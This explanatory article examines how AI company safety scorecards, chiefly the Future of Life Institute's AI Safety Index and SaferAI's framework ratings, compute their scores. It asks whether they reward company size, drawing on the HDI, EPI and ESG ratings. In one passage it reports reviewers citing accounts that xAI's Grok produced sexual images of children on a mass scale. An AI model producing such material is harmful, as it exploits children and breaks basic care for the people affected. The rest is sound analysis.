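# How to Build AI Company Safety Scorecards That Do Not Just Measure Size and Resources

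## What do public safety ratings of AI companies measure, and how are the scores calculated?

An AI company safety scorecard is a published assessment that grades each company on how well it handles the dangers of the AI systems it builds. Several nonprofit organisations produce scorecards, using company documents, questionnaires, news reports and test results. They combine dozens of findings into one letter or number for each company, which journalists, companies and policymakers use to compare developers.

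A safety score should show how much care a company takes, but it may only show how big the company is. A developer with thousands of employees and billions in funding can more easily write long reports, answer questionnaires and pay outside testers, so a scorecard that counts those things will tend to favour it whether or not its products are safer. Here, size means headcount, funding, revenue or computing power. It is distinct from capability, which is how well a company's models perform general tasks, though large companies often have capable models. Some of the link between size and score may reflect better safety, since safety work costs money. Size bias is the part that does not, and looking for it requires knowing how raters calculate their scores.

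### From indicators to a single number

Most scorecards rest on a composite score, a single number that combines several indicators. An indicator is one measured item, such as whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy. The rater begins by choosing which companies to include and which indicators to count, and then collects evidence on every company for every indicator. The results come in different units (a yes or no, a page count, a percentage of test questions), so the rater has to put them on a common scale, a step called normalisation. Next the rater gives each indicator a weight, which is the multiplier it carries in the total. Last comes aggregation, the rule that combines the weighted indicators. The usual rule is a weighted average:

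score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a company's normalised value on one indicator, each w is that indicator's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

A scorecard could rate three invented companies on two indicators: how many pages of safety documentation each company published with its latest model, and whether it has a public whistleblowing policy. Dividing each page count by the highest, 200, puts both indicators on a scale from 0 to 1.

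| Company | Pages (normalised) | Policy (normalised) | Score with equal weights | Score with 0.75 of the weight on pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 (1.00) | No (0) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B | 80 (0.40) | Yes (1) | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| C | 20 (0.10) | Yes (1) | 0.55 | 0.33 |

With equal weights, B ranks first and A last. With three quarters of the weight on page counts, A ranks first and C last, even though no company has changed what it does. If A also has the largest documentation team, the second set of weights makes the safety score partly a measure of headcount.

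### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a widely reported example. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The index's fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies, which the institute picks mainly for the capability of their models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

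The institute groups 37 indicators into six domains. Risk Assessment covers the tests a company runs on its flagship model, including whether it checks if the model can help with biological weapons and whether outsiders can test the model before release. Current Harms combines four safety benchmarks (standardised sets of test questions) with indicators on privacy, watermarking, reported incidents and military use. Safety Frameworks covers only the documents in which companies set out the severe risks they will watch for and what they will do if those risks appear. Existential Safety covers whether the company has a credible plan for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, and whether it does relevant research. Governance & Accountability has one indicator on the company's legal structure and three on whistleblowing. Information Sharing, the largest domain, has ten indicators,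 including whether the company discloses the standing instructions it gives its models, has signed various voluntary agreements, and answered the institute's own survey.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence until 3 June 2026, mostly from public sources: technical reports, policies, research papers, interviews and journalism. They also sent the companies a survey of 35 questions, and five of the nine replied. They compiled the evidence into grading sheets that listed their findings on each company for each indicator. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, for example, the entry on biological and chemical risk describes adversarial testing by nine biology experts and two chemistry experts, long virology tasks, and tests of whether the model could help someone get past the screening of DNA orders. For the DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral models, it reads "Not Mentioned". A reviewer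 cannot tell from such an entry whether a company ran no tests or ran them and published nothing. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to separate from poor practice because companies control what they disclose, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in the domains closest to his or her expertise. Reviewers used absolute standards, so all nine companies could in principle pass or fail. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so a reviewer who thought whistleblowing protection mattered far more than legal structure could grade accordingly. Reviewers therefore normalise and weight the indicators using their own judgement rather than a recorded formula.

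The institute then converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers on the US university scale, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero, and a plus or minus changes the grade by about a third of a point. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight to get the overall score.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Risk Assessment (6 indicators) | Current Harms (9) | Safety Frameworks (4) | Existential Safety (4) | Governance & Accountability (4) | Information Sharing (10) | Answered survey |
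|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
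| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

The letter grades are less precise than the scores behind them. Anthropic's six domain letters average 2.55, but its overall score is 2.66. All nine companies' printed scores are higher than the average of their printed letters, probably because the institute rounds each average down to the nearest grade boundary. This matters when companies have similar scores. OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute's report lists it as a C in the table but a C+ in one line of the text. Z.ai scores 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, but a ranking recalculated from the letters would put Alibaba Cloud ahead.

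Weighting the domains equally gives the indicators unequal weights, because the domains contain different numbers of them. If a reviewer weighted all the indicators within each domain equally, one indicator in Governance & Accountability would carry about 4.2% of the overall score, and one in Information Sharing about 1.7%. The three whistleblowing indicators would together carry 12.5%, compared with 7.4% for the four safety benchmarks. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the seven reviewers graded in anything like this way, how much they disagreed, or whether one severe reviewer moved a company down a place.

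The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest overall scores. Answering may have raised their scores, because it is itself an indicator and because the replies gave reviewers information the companies had not made public. It is just as possible that companies with more safety work to report were more willing to answer.

### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, has a narrower scope and uses a more mechanical procedure. It rates the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul where AI developers promised to write them. Only five of the twelve (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) also appear in the AI Safety Index. The others include Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and smaller developers such as Cohere and Magic.

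SaferAI's researchers score each framework on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist, and the possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A framework scores 0% if it does not mention the matter and 100% if it meets the highest standard the researchers can conceive of. Firmer commitments score higher, so "we will" scores above "we may consider". The scores do not need to be normalised because every criterion uses the same scale.

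The criteria fall under four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Within each dimension, criteria are grouped, and both the groups and the criteria have weights. For example, how well a framework covers the risks known from the literature counts for half of its group, and that group counts for 40% of risk identification. The criterion is therefore worth 5% of the overall score, so a company that raised its mark on it from 50% to 75% would gain 1.25 percentage points overall. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four dimensions, which average to an overall score of 34%, the highest of the twelve companies.

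For a few criteria, SaferAI uses the higher of two marks instead of an average. For example, a company can earn credit for its security measures either by showing that they are sufficient or by committing to have a strong outside party verify them. This rule could help a small developer that cannot do everything in-house, if it can afford the outside party.

Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it for consistency across companies. They acknowledge that their marks also involve judgement, since the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not sharp. Unlike the AI Safety Index, SaferAI publishes the marks, the weights and the reasons, so a reader who disagrees with a weight can change it and recalculate the ranking.

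### Documents, practices and model behaviour

SaferAI rates companies' written frameworks, so a company with strong internal controls will score badly if its framework is thin, and a company that ignores an impressive framework will still score well. SaferAI accepts this limitation in order to compare companies fairly. *Towards quantitative AI risk management* presented SaferAI's first ratings, with grades out of 5. Those ratings also drew on research papers and on the technical reports that companies publish with their models. SaferAI dropped those sources partly because some companies publish far more than others, which could give larger companies an advantage.

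The AI Safety Index mainly aims to rate what a company does to test, control and govern its models. Its reviewers see most of these practices only through documents, so the distinction between rating practices and rating documents is not sharp, but some indicators do go beyond the documents. Meta's whistleblowing policy earned reasonable marks for its content, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways, which a rating of documents alone would have missed. What a rating measures can also change how companies rank. SaferAI puts Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind, whereas the index puts Google DeepMind more than half a grade point above Meta.

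Other raters test how a company's models behave instead of assessing the company. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported on one that compares leading models acting as autonomous agents. It found large differences, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, doing worst. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, publishes scorecards of individual models, with explicit weights, on a site called RiskRubric. The alliance explained that a later revision removed a reputation component worth 5% of the score, which had tied the vendor's track record to the model's behaviour. The revision also added a component worth 16% for whether a model stays within its assigned scope, and cut the weight of security from 25% to 20%. Tests of behaviour give no credit for a long policy document, which removes one way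 headcount can affect a score, though they may reward capability instead.

The AI Safety Index also measures some behaviour through the benchmarks in its Current Harms domain, where the companies rank differently. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both receive a C- for Current Harms and an F for Risk Assessment. Reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than they had expected, but its published testing for dangerous capabilities gave them almost nothing to grade. xAI does better on its safety framework, with a D, than on Current Harms, where it receives an F and reviewers cited reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children on a mass scale. The overall score averages these results, so readers cannot tell from the final letter alone which kind of failing lowered it.

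Mistral, which came last, disputes what the index grades. In a statement for Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the company argued that the index penalises open-source efforts like its own, because the businesses that download its models decide how to adapt them and can add the safety controls they need. The argument has some force for indicators such as the one on preventing customers from removing a model's safeguards, because a developer largely gives up that power when it releases the parameters. The argument is much weaker for the rest of Mistral's grades. Any company can publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, whatever its release strategy, and Mistral had published neither.

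### Who uses the ratings, and how they read them

Journalists are the most visible users of these ratings. The Future of Life Institute lists *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times*, Reuters and *Nature* among the outlets that covered its previous edition. The institute also writes for regulators and asks for their feedback to make the indicators more useful to them. Model scorecards are intended for businesses that buy AI. The Cloud Security Alliance offers its scorecard as evidence for a firm's risk register and as support for the decision to approve a model.

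Readers tend to interpret a grade either as a position in a ranking or as an absolute mark. In Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), the news agency AFP introduced the index as a "semiannual safety ranking" with Anthropic at the top. Krishan (2026) went further in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, opening with "the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts". Krishan meant the phrase ironically, since the article was about Anthropic's reported link to a missile strike on a school in Iran, but the irony works only because readers take the top grade to mean the safest company. With the headline *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, eWeek instead treated the grade as a school mark, by which even the leader did poorly.

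The absolute reading is closer to what the reviewers did, because they graded against fixed standards. On either reading, the grade is an average of expert opinions on mostly public evidence, not an estimate of how likely a company is to cause harm. Axios pointed out that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who share serious concerns about advanced AI. A panel with other concerns might well give less weight to existential safety and more to everyday harms.

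Companies also pay attention to the ratings. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and that more than half now answer it, after little interest at first. The institute also lists steps by which each company could raise its next score "with relatively modest effort". Alibaba Cloud's list includes publishing a full safety framework and publicising a whistleblower policy. A company that follows its list will do more of whatever the indicators reward. A rater who rewards paperwork can therefore expect more of it, and can expect it soonest from the companies with the most staff to write it.

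## What happened when ratings in other fields were checked against wealth and company size?

Researchers tested ratings of countries and companies for links with wealth and size decades before anyone rated AI developers. They usually calculate the correlation between the scores and a measure of wealth or size. The correlation is 1 if the two rise together in a straight line, 0 if there is no straight-line relationship, and -1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one that a straight line can predict from the other, which is 81% for a correlation of 0.9 but only 25% for a correlation of 0.5. A rank correlation compares positions in two rankings instead of the values behind them.

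A high correlation between ratings and wealth or company size does not show how much of the link is due to bias, and most of the disagreement in the cases below is about that question.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) launched the Human Development Index (HDI) in 1990 as a broader measure of how well people live than income alone. The index is an equally weighted average of life expectancy, education and income per person. In the first edition, the UNDP wrote that the index "ranks countries very differently to GNP per capita" (gross national product per person).

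The economist Mark McGillivray tested that claim in 1991 on 119 countries. *Composite Indices of Human Well-being* (McGillivray and Noorbakhsh, 2004) reports that the HDI had a correlation of 0.859 with the logarithm of GNP per person, and a rank correlation of 0.889. McGillivray concluded that for many groups of countries the index was redundant because it added little to GNP figures. Later tests of whether the correlation was significantly below 0.90 or 0.70 led to the same conclusion, although McGillivray and Noorbakhsh concede that both thresholds are arbitrary.

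A measure can be redundant without being biased. If people in richer countries really do live longer and get more schooling, an accurate measure of well-being will track income closely. It would be redundant only because readers could have learned nearly as much from the income figures they already had.

Part of the link exists because income is one of the index's three components. The UNDP limited income's effect at first. The 1990 index counted income on a logarithmic scale and gave countries no further credit above $4,861 a year, the average official poverty line in nine industrial countries.

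An index can correlate strongly with income even when income is not one of its components. *Measuring Non-Economic Well-Being Achievement* (McGillivray, 2005) combined life expectancy, adult literacy and school enrolment into an index for 173 countries. Its correlation with the logarithm of income was 0.833, compared with 0.923 for the full Human Development Index (HDI), which includes income. Income could therefore predict 69% of the variation in the first index and 85% in the HDI.

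The reason is that the components rise together across the world as a whole. Within narrower groups of countries they do so much less, as McGillivray and Noorbakhsh found with the 2002 index:

| Countries | HDI and income | Life expectancy and income | Education and income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| High HDI | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Medium HDI | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Low HDI | 0.57 | 0.39 | -0.04 |

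Among the countries with the lowest HDI scores, income does not predict education. The correlation is weaker in this group partly because correlations shrink when a sample covers a narrower range. Even so, a single correlation across all the countries rated would hide the fact that an index can add almost nothing to income data when comparing Norway with Niger and still be useful for comparing Niger with its neighbours.

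Because the HDI's components are so strongly linked, a wide range of weights produces almost the same index. Cahill (2002), in *Is the Human Development Index Redundant?*, said the index could therefore be called either redundant or robust. McGillivray and Noorbakhsh gave income no weight and divided the weight between the other two components in four different ways, and each version had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the official index. A ranking would also barely move under different weights if every indicator were measuring wealth, so this stability alone doesn't show that a rating is good.

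Defenders of the HDI have two good replies. The first is that the UNDP wanted to draw governments' attention to health and education, and McGillivray and Noorbakhsh accept that statistical redundancy matters much less for that purpose. The second is that the most informative countries are those that do better or worse than their income predicts. The UNDP publishes the gap between each country's income rank and its HDI rank, and in 2005 McGillivray, who had made the original charge of redundancy, formalized this idea.

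McGillivray drew the line that best predicts the income-free index from income:

predicted index = -0.755 + 0.089 × ln(income per person)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Tajikistan had an income of $1,152 per person, for which the line predicts -0.13. Its actual value was 0.05, which beat the prediction by 0.18, the most of any of the 173 countries. Luxembourg had the highest income, at $50,061. The line predicts 0.21, but its actual value was 0.10, so it ranked 163rd after adjusting for income. Of the 15 countries that most exceeded their predictions, 11 had centrally planned economies or had recently moved away from them.

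These gaps, called residuals, are uncorrelated with income by construction, so they aren't redundant with it. But they are harder to interpret than the original scores. A residual includes measurement error and anything else that affects health or schooling. It also excludes the health and schooling typical of countries at the same income level, even if a country's government paid for them. McGillivray interprets the residual as a country's success in turning income into other kinds of well-being, but admits this may be contentious.

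### The Environmental Performance Index

Researchers at Yale and Columbia publish the Environmental Performance Index (EPI) every two years. The 2026 edition scores 177 countries on 47 indicators, with 45% of the weight on ecosystem vitality, 30% on climate change and 25% on environmental health. Unlike the HDI, the EPI is not designed to measure income, but its scores are "highly correlated with country wealth", according to State of the Planet's *New Environmental Performance Index Highlights Sustainability Gains and the Challenges Ahead* (2026), an article from Columbia's climate school. European countries take 19 of the top 20 places.

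The link between wealth and scores varies by indicator. Rukovets (2024) explains in *New Report Provides a Ranking of Sustainability Around the World* that richer countries can pay for cleaner drinking water, waste management and renewable energy, but they also consume more, which leads to more emissions, waste and damage to ecosystems. In the 2024 edition of the ranking, scores rose with wealth overall, but the gains shrank at higher incomes.

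The 2026 results show the same split within single countries. The United States, in 27th place, does well on environmental health and worse on biodiversity and climate change. Japan is the only country outside Europe in the top 20, yet it ranks 139th for agricultural sustainability, where many of the leading European countries are also weak. These examples suggest which groups of indicators account for the link with wealth, but they do not establish how strong the link is in each group.

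*Composite environmental indices* (Stevens et al., 2023) gives firmer evidence that the choice of indicators matters. It compares ten environmental indices, separating those that cover only the natural environment from those, like the EPI, that also include human health, welfare or policy. The broader indices tended to agree with each other, but their rankings were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with those of the environment-only indices. Stevens et al. point to indicators such as safe drinking water, sanitation and mortality, on which rich countries score well and poor countries badly. These indicators measure something important, but a country can improve them by building treatment plants and hospitals while its forests and rivers decline.

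Stevens et al. also compared the 2018 EPI ranking with a ranking by ecological footprint, which is the area of productive land and sea needed to supply what a population consumes and absorb its waste. On a scale from 0 to 100, countries' positions in the two rankings differed by 45 points on average. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 33 points, and two exactly opposite rankings by 50. Countries near the top of one ranking were therefore mostly near the bottom of the other.

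Hlabisa (2025), in *Green on Paper, Heavy on Earth*, found much the same pattern in more recent data on 168 countries. Countries with better EPI scores tended to have larger ecological footprints per person (correlation 0.57, rank correlation 0.65). Hlabisa attributes this mainly to affluence. Rich countries can clean up at home while importing goods whose production damages the environment elsewhere. Germany, for example, has one of the highest EPI scores and a large footprint.

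This does not prove the EPI wrong. Its correlation of 0.57 with the footprint leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained, and the EPI rewards progress towards policy goals, while the footprint adds up consumption. The 2024 edition introduced measures of how fast countries are cutting their greenhouse gas emissions. On such a measure, a rich country with high but falling emissions can score better than a poor country with low but rising emissions. Whether that is fair depends on whether the index is meant to show effort or harm, which readers cannot tell from a country's rank alone. Stevens et al. describe how a director of two New Zealand dairy organisations cited the country's high rank in another index to argue that its farming did less environmental harm than farming elsewhere, even though that index included the burden of disease and people's satisfaction with their water.

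The EPI openly plots its scores against GDP per person and highlights countries that do better or worse than others at the same income, much as defenders of the HDI do. This works less well for the EPI because adjusting for wealth cannot make up for an indicator that the index leaves out. Comparing Germany only with other rich countries would remove the advantage that money gives it in sanitation, but would still not count the damage done by its imports.

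### Corporate sustainability ratings

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings are the closest precedent for AI company scorecards, because agencies rate companies largely on what those companies disclose. Investors use the scores to decide which shares to hold. Much of the research on size bias concerns one database. According to *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (2024), ASSET4 produced the database's original scores before Refinitiv acquired ASSET4, and Refinitiv took the name LSEG in 2023 after the London Stock Exchange bought it.

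*Size bias in refinitiv ESG data* (Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel, 2023) repeated a 2020 study of the ASSET4 scores. In the 2020 study, companies tended to score higher the larger they were, the more resources they had for providing ESG data, and the more ESG data was available on them. The study attributed this to organisational legitimacy, the idea that companies need the public to see them as behaving properly, which gives large companies more reason to report what they do because they attract more attention. But it also raised the possibility that the scoring method itself favoured companies with more resources.

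Between the two studies, Refinitiv changed how it handled company size and claimed to have minimised the bias. Dobrick and colleagues tested this claim using a linear mixed model, as the original study had. This kind of model estimates how much scores rise with size on average, while accounting for related observations, such as several years of scores for one company. The researchers also controlled for other company characteristics and found that the bias was still there.

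*Size Bias in Refinitiv Datasets*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, reports how large the effect is. The retest measured company size by number of employees, total assets, market value and revenue. The table shows how many points a score rises, on average, for each additional unit of company size.

| Score | Earlier estimate (2019) | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ESG | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| Environmental | 4.0 | 6.7 |
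| Social | Not analysed | 6.3 |
| Governance | Not analysed | 3.7 |

Mirova does not define a unit of size. Researchers often measure company size in natural logarithms, and if Mirova did too, a company one unit larger than another is about 2.7 times its size. A company ten times the size of another would then score about 13 points higher overall on a 0-to-100 scale. That difference could easily decide which of two companies an investor chooses.

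Mirova concludes that the bias has grown since 2019, but the two estimates may not be comparable. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021) documented widespread changes that Refinitiv had made to its historical scores, and found that some test results depended on whether they used the original or the rewritten data. Some of the rise from 3.5 to 5.8 could therefore come from changes in the database or in the companies it covers. The evidence that the bias remained after Refinitiv's correction is stronger than the evidence that it grew.

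Company size affects governance scores little more than half as much as it affects environmental scores. This may be because listed companies of every size have to disclose basic facts about their boards and shareholders, while measuring emissions across many sites and suppliers takes specialist staff. If so, size affects scores most where disclosure is voluntary and expensive.

Refinitiv's treatment of missing data would have the same effect. When a company does not report an item, the method can treat that item as the worst possible performance. Suppose two companies follow the same eight of ten good practices, but one has a sustainability department and reports all eight, while the other reports four. If each reported practice earns ten points, the first company scores 80 and the second 40. Refinitiv also scores companies relative to their peers, so a smaller company's score can fall when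 its larger competitors publish more, even if it changes nothing.

*The pitfalls of (non-definitive) Environmental, Social, and Governance scoring methodology* (2023) describes how a company that discloses ESG information for the first time, or updates its earlier disclosures, might appear more sustainable "even though nothing has changed". The new disclosure can also alter other companies' scores, because scores depend on the rest of the industry group.

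Large companies may also score higher because they behave better, and they may have more to report because they do more. The 2020 study found that size, resources, available data and scores all rise together, which fits this explanation as well as it fits bias. To separate the two, a researcher would need evidence of companies' conduct that does not depend on what they choose to disclose.

Comparing rating agencies is another way to learn where the link comes from. *The influence of firm size on ESG score controlling for ratings agency* (Gregory, 2024) found that larger companies scored higher at every agency studied, but the strength of the link varied by agency. Gregory argues that this counts against the legitimacy explanation. If public pressure made large companies behave better, that should show up whoever rated them. Different results for the same companies suggest that the agencies'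 methods matter.

The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because agencies also differ in what they try to measure. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) divided the causes of disagreement among six major agencies into scope (which topics an agency covers), measurement (which indicators it uses for the same topic) and weight, and attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement. Two agencies that both claim to rate a company's treatment of its workers might therefore use quite different evidence, such as a written policy or a record of accidents, and one kind may depend much more on size than the other.

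Gregory also tested each combination of agency and industrial sector separately, and many showed no significant link between size and score. Those agencies may still be biased, since a real link can go undetected in a small group of companies, but a finding about one database may not hold for the whole industry. Gregory also found that outliers drove part of the effect. Ordinary regression estimates an average relationship, which a few extreme companies can pull upwards. Quantile regression, which estimates the median or other points of the distribution, is less sensitive to them, and it gave different results. Outliers are a bigger problem in a scorecard of nine companies, where one very large company with a high score could produce most of the correlation.

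*Sustainability Matters* warns that biases of this kind can tilt portfolios in ways investors did not intend. A fund that buys only the best-rated companies could end up holding mostly large ones, and its managers might attribute its results to sustainability. Dobrick and colleagues proposed a correction factor that investors could apply to the scores. Mirova thinks Refinitiv should apply it instead, so that clients do not have to correct scores that Refinitiv says it has already fixed.

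### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The problem also affects ratings of AI policy. The Global Index on Responsible AI scores 135 countries, rather than companies, on how well their governments protect people from harm by AI. Its method, described in *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), gives 60% of the weight to government policies and programmes, 10% to the involvement of civil society organisations, and 30% to "enabling conditions". These conditions are measured by 15 indicators from outside sources, including the rule of law, cybersecurity, digital skills, and how affordable a phone or similar device is for the poorest 40% of the population.

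Several of these conditions are easier for a rich country to meet. Adeleke and colleagues include them because they affect whether a country can carry out responsible AI policies and whether those policies work. That aim is reasonable, but the resulting score mixes what a government has done about AI with the circumstances in which it governs. If two countries had identical AI policies and equally active civil societies, but one scored 30 points higher on enabling conditions, that country would score 9 points higher overall.

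*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 55 out of 100 in the Global North and 27 in the Global South, its terms for developed and developing economies. Most of that gap must come from policy, not enabling conditions. Enabling conditions carry 30% of the weight, so the two groups would have to differ on them by 93 points out of 100 to produce the 28-point gap alone. National frameworks in the Global North cover an average of 11.1 of the 17 policy topics, compared with 4.7 in the Global South, and are more often legally binding.

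The gap between North and South is also only a rough guide to any link with income. The Global South category includes rich countries such as Singapore and Saudi Arabia, and much of the North's lead in binding rules comes from membership of the European Union. The EU's AI Act accounts for 51 of the 76 cases in which a country's rules on a topic became enforceable after the first edition. Less wealthy EU members get the same credit for that law as wealthy ones. Brazil (11th) and Chile (14th) also rank ahead of richer countries such as Switzerland (19th), the United States (27th) and Singapore (40th).

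The paper reports no correlation between the index's scores and national income. A statistical audit compared 47 versions of the ranking, using different weights and methods of calculation, but did not compare the ranking with income. Any stability under different weights could therefore come from indicators that share a common cause, a possibility Cahill raised about the HDI. However, the audit found that some countries' ranks were sensitive to the weights, which suggests that the index's indicators are less alike than the HDI's.

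Income enters the calculation in one place. When a country has no data for an enabling condition and no earlier figure is available, the ranking normally uses the average for countries in the same region and income group. A poor country with unusually good consumer protection but no data on it would therefore receive a score typical of its poor neighbours. The effect on the whole ranking is small, because each of these indicators covers 96% of the countries on average, but it is larger for a few places. When the auditors replaced the estimates with zeros, Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda each moved by ten or more positions. Zero is a harsh assumption, but missing data require some assumption, and the choice matters most for the countries with the least data.

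### How wealth and size enter a score

Wealth affects a rating most visibly through an indicator that measures wealth or something close to it, such as income in the HDI or the price of a phone in the Global Index on Responsible AI. This effect is also the easiest to check, since anyone with the data can remove the indicator and recalculate. Deleting income from the HDI removed only a small part of its link to wealth, because health and schooling also depend on income. Changing the weights achieves little for the same reason. To weaken the link much further, the rater would have to add indicators that do not rise with wealth.

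The EPI shows how a score can favour rich countries even when income is not one of its indicators. A rater who counts many things that money improves and few that money makes worse will produce a score that rises with wealth. Each indicator may be defensible on its own, so checking them one by one will not reveal the problem. The rater has to ask what harm the largest or richest subjects cause, and whether the score counts it.

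ESG ratings rely on company disclosures, which reflect both a company's conduct and its capacity to document that conduct. Scoring a missing disclosure as a failure therefore penalises companies for having few people to write reports. Raters do this because giving silent companies the benefit of the doubt would reward those with something to hide. Filling gaps with the average for similar companies avoids both extremes, but assumes that a small company behaves like other small companies, just as the Global Index on Responsible AI assumes that a poor country resembles its poor neighbours. Only leaving the gap visible, for example by publishing a range of possible scores, avoids building in an assumption, but it makes the ranking less definite. AI raters face the same choice when an item on a grading sheet is marked "Not Mentioned".

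## Which indicators in AI company ratings reward size?

The Future of Life Institute intends the grading standards of its AI Safety Index to be the same "regardless of company size or geography", but the same standard can be much harder for a small company to meet. Any developer can publish a whistleblowing policy, but few can afford a laboratory trial of whether a chatbot helps novices do dangerous biology. How much the index rewards size depends partly on what share of its indicators require such expensive work.

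The table sorts the 33 indicators that are not safety benchmarks by how a company's size could affect its marks. The four benchmarks raise the separate question of whether they measure safety or capability. The last column shows what each group's share of the overall score would be if reviewers weighted the indicators equally within each domain, although they were free to weight them differently.

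| Effect of size | Indicators | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Costs staff or money (9) | Dangerous capability evaluations; human uplift trials; independent review of safety evaluations; external testing before release; bug bounties; watermarking; internal monitoring and control; technical safety research; support for outside researchers | 28% |
| Cheap for any company (10) | Protecting safeguards from fine-tuning; user privacy; company structure; whistleblowing policy transparency; whistleblowing policy quality; publishing system prompts; publishing a behaviour specification; signing the EU code of practice; signing the Seoul commitments; endorsing a statement on superintelligence | 25% |
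| Rewards disclosure itself (10) | Explaining how tests draw out a model's full abilities; the four safety framework indicators; existential safety strategy; reporting to the G7; answering the institute's survey; reporting incidents to governments; openness about extreme risks | 30% |
| May penalise size (4) | Safety incidents; military use; whistleblowing track record; policy engagement | 10% |

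Several of these placements are debatable. Signing the EU code is easy, but complying with it can mean paying outside evaluators. Policy engagement can raise the score of a company that sends staff to testify for regulation and lower the score of one that lobbies against it. The safety framework indicators are under disclosure because reviewers grade a published document, but writing a good framework takes specialists. Moving those four indicators to the costly group would raise its share from 28% to 45%. Either way, costly and disclosure indicators together make up nearly 60% of the score, about six times as much as the indicators that may penalise size.

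### Counts, shares and yes-or-no items

The effect of size also depends on whether an indicator is a count, a share or a yes-or-no item. Two invented companies show the difference:

| | 200-person company | 4,000-person company |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 20 | 100 |
| Safety papers per year (count) | 10 | 50 |
| Staff who work on safety (share) | 10% | 2.5% |
| Publishes safety research (yes or no) | Yes | Yes |

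The larger company scores higher on the count, the smaller one scores higher on the share, and they tie on the yes-or-no item. All three are legitimate measures of different things. The count reflects how much research the company contributes, and the share reflects how high a priority safety is. The yes-or-no item is the easiest for a small company to meet, but it gives one weak paper the same credit as fifty good ones.

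Most entries on the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets are written descriptions, so reviewers decide what counts. Some include a number with nothing to compare it to. For example, the institute recorded that Z.ai's safety centre had at least ten full-time technical staff, but didn't give the total headcount reviewers would need to calculate the share of staff working there. Reviewers raised the framework grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly for having dedicated safety teams.

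### Indicators that cost staff or money

Many safety tests cost about the same whoever runs them, so they take a larger share of a small company's budget. OpenAI, for example, compared GPT-5.5 with 19 PhD-level scientists on one biology test and with 12 on another. A 200-person company would need just as many scientists to make the same comparison.

Technical safety research is the clearest case of an indicator that affects grades and costs a lot to do well on. The Future of Life Institute compiled its evidence by starting from AILabWatch, a website that tracks companies' safety research, and adding newer publications and companies the site did not cover. Reviewers who are given a list of publications may be tempted to count them, and a company with more researchers will usually have a longer list.

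The effect shows in the Existential Safety domain, where only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above an F. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at these three companies. The institute says they scored higher only because they had stronger records of research and support for outside researchers. Both indicators require staff or money, so most of the difference between companies in this domain comes from indicators that favor size. The higher grades may still be deserved, since more research on controlling AI is useful whoever produces it. The invented 200-person company, with ten papers a year, could probably earn more than an F, because reviewers saw little sign that most of the failing companies had engaged with the problem. But it would struggle to match a company with five times as many papers.

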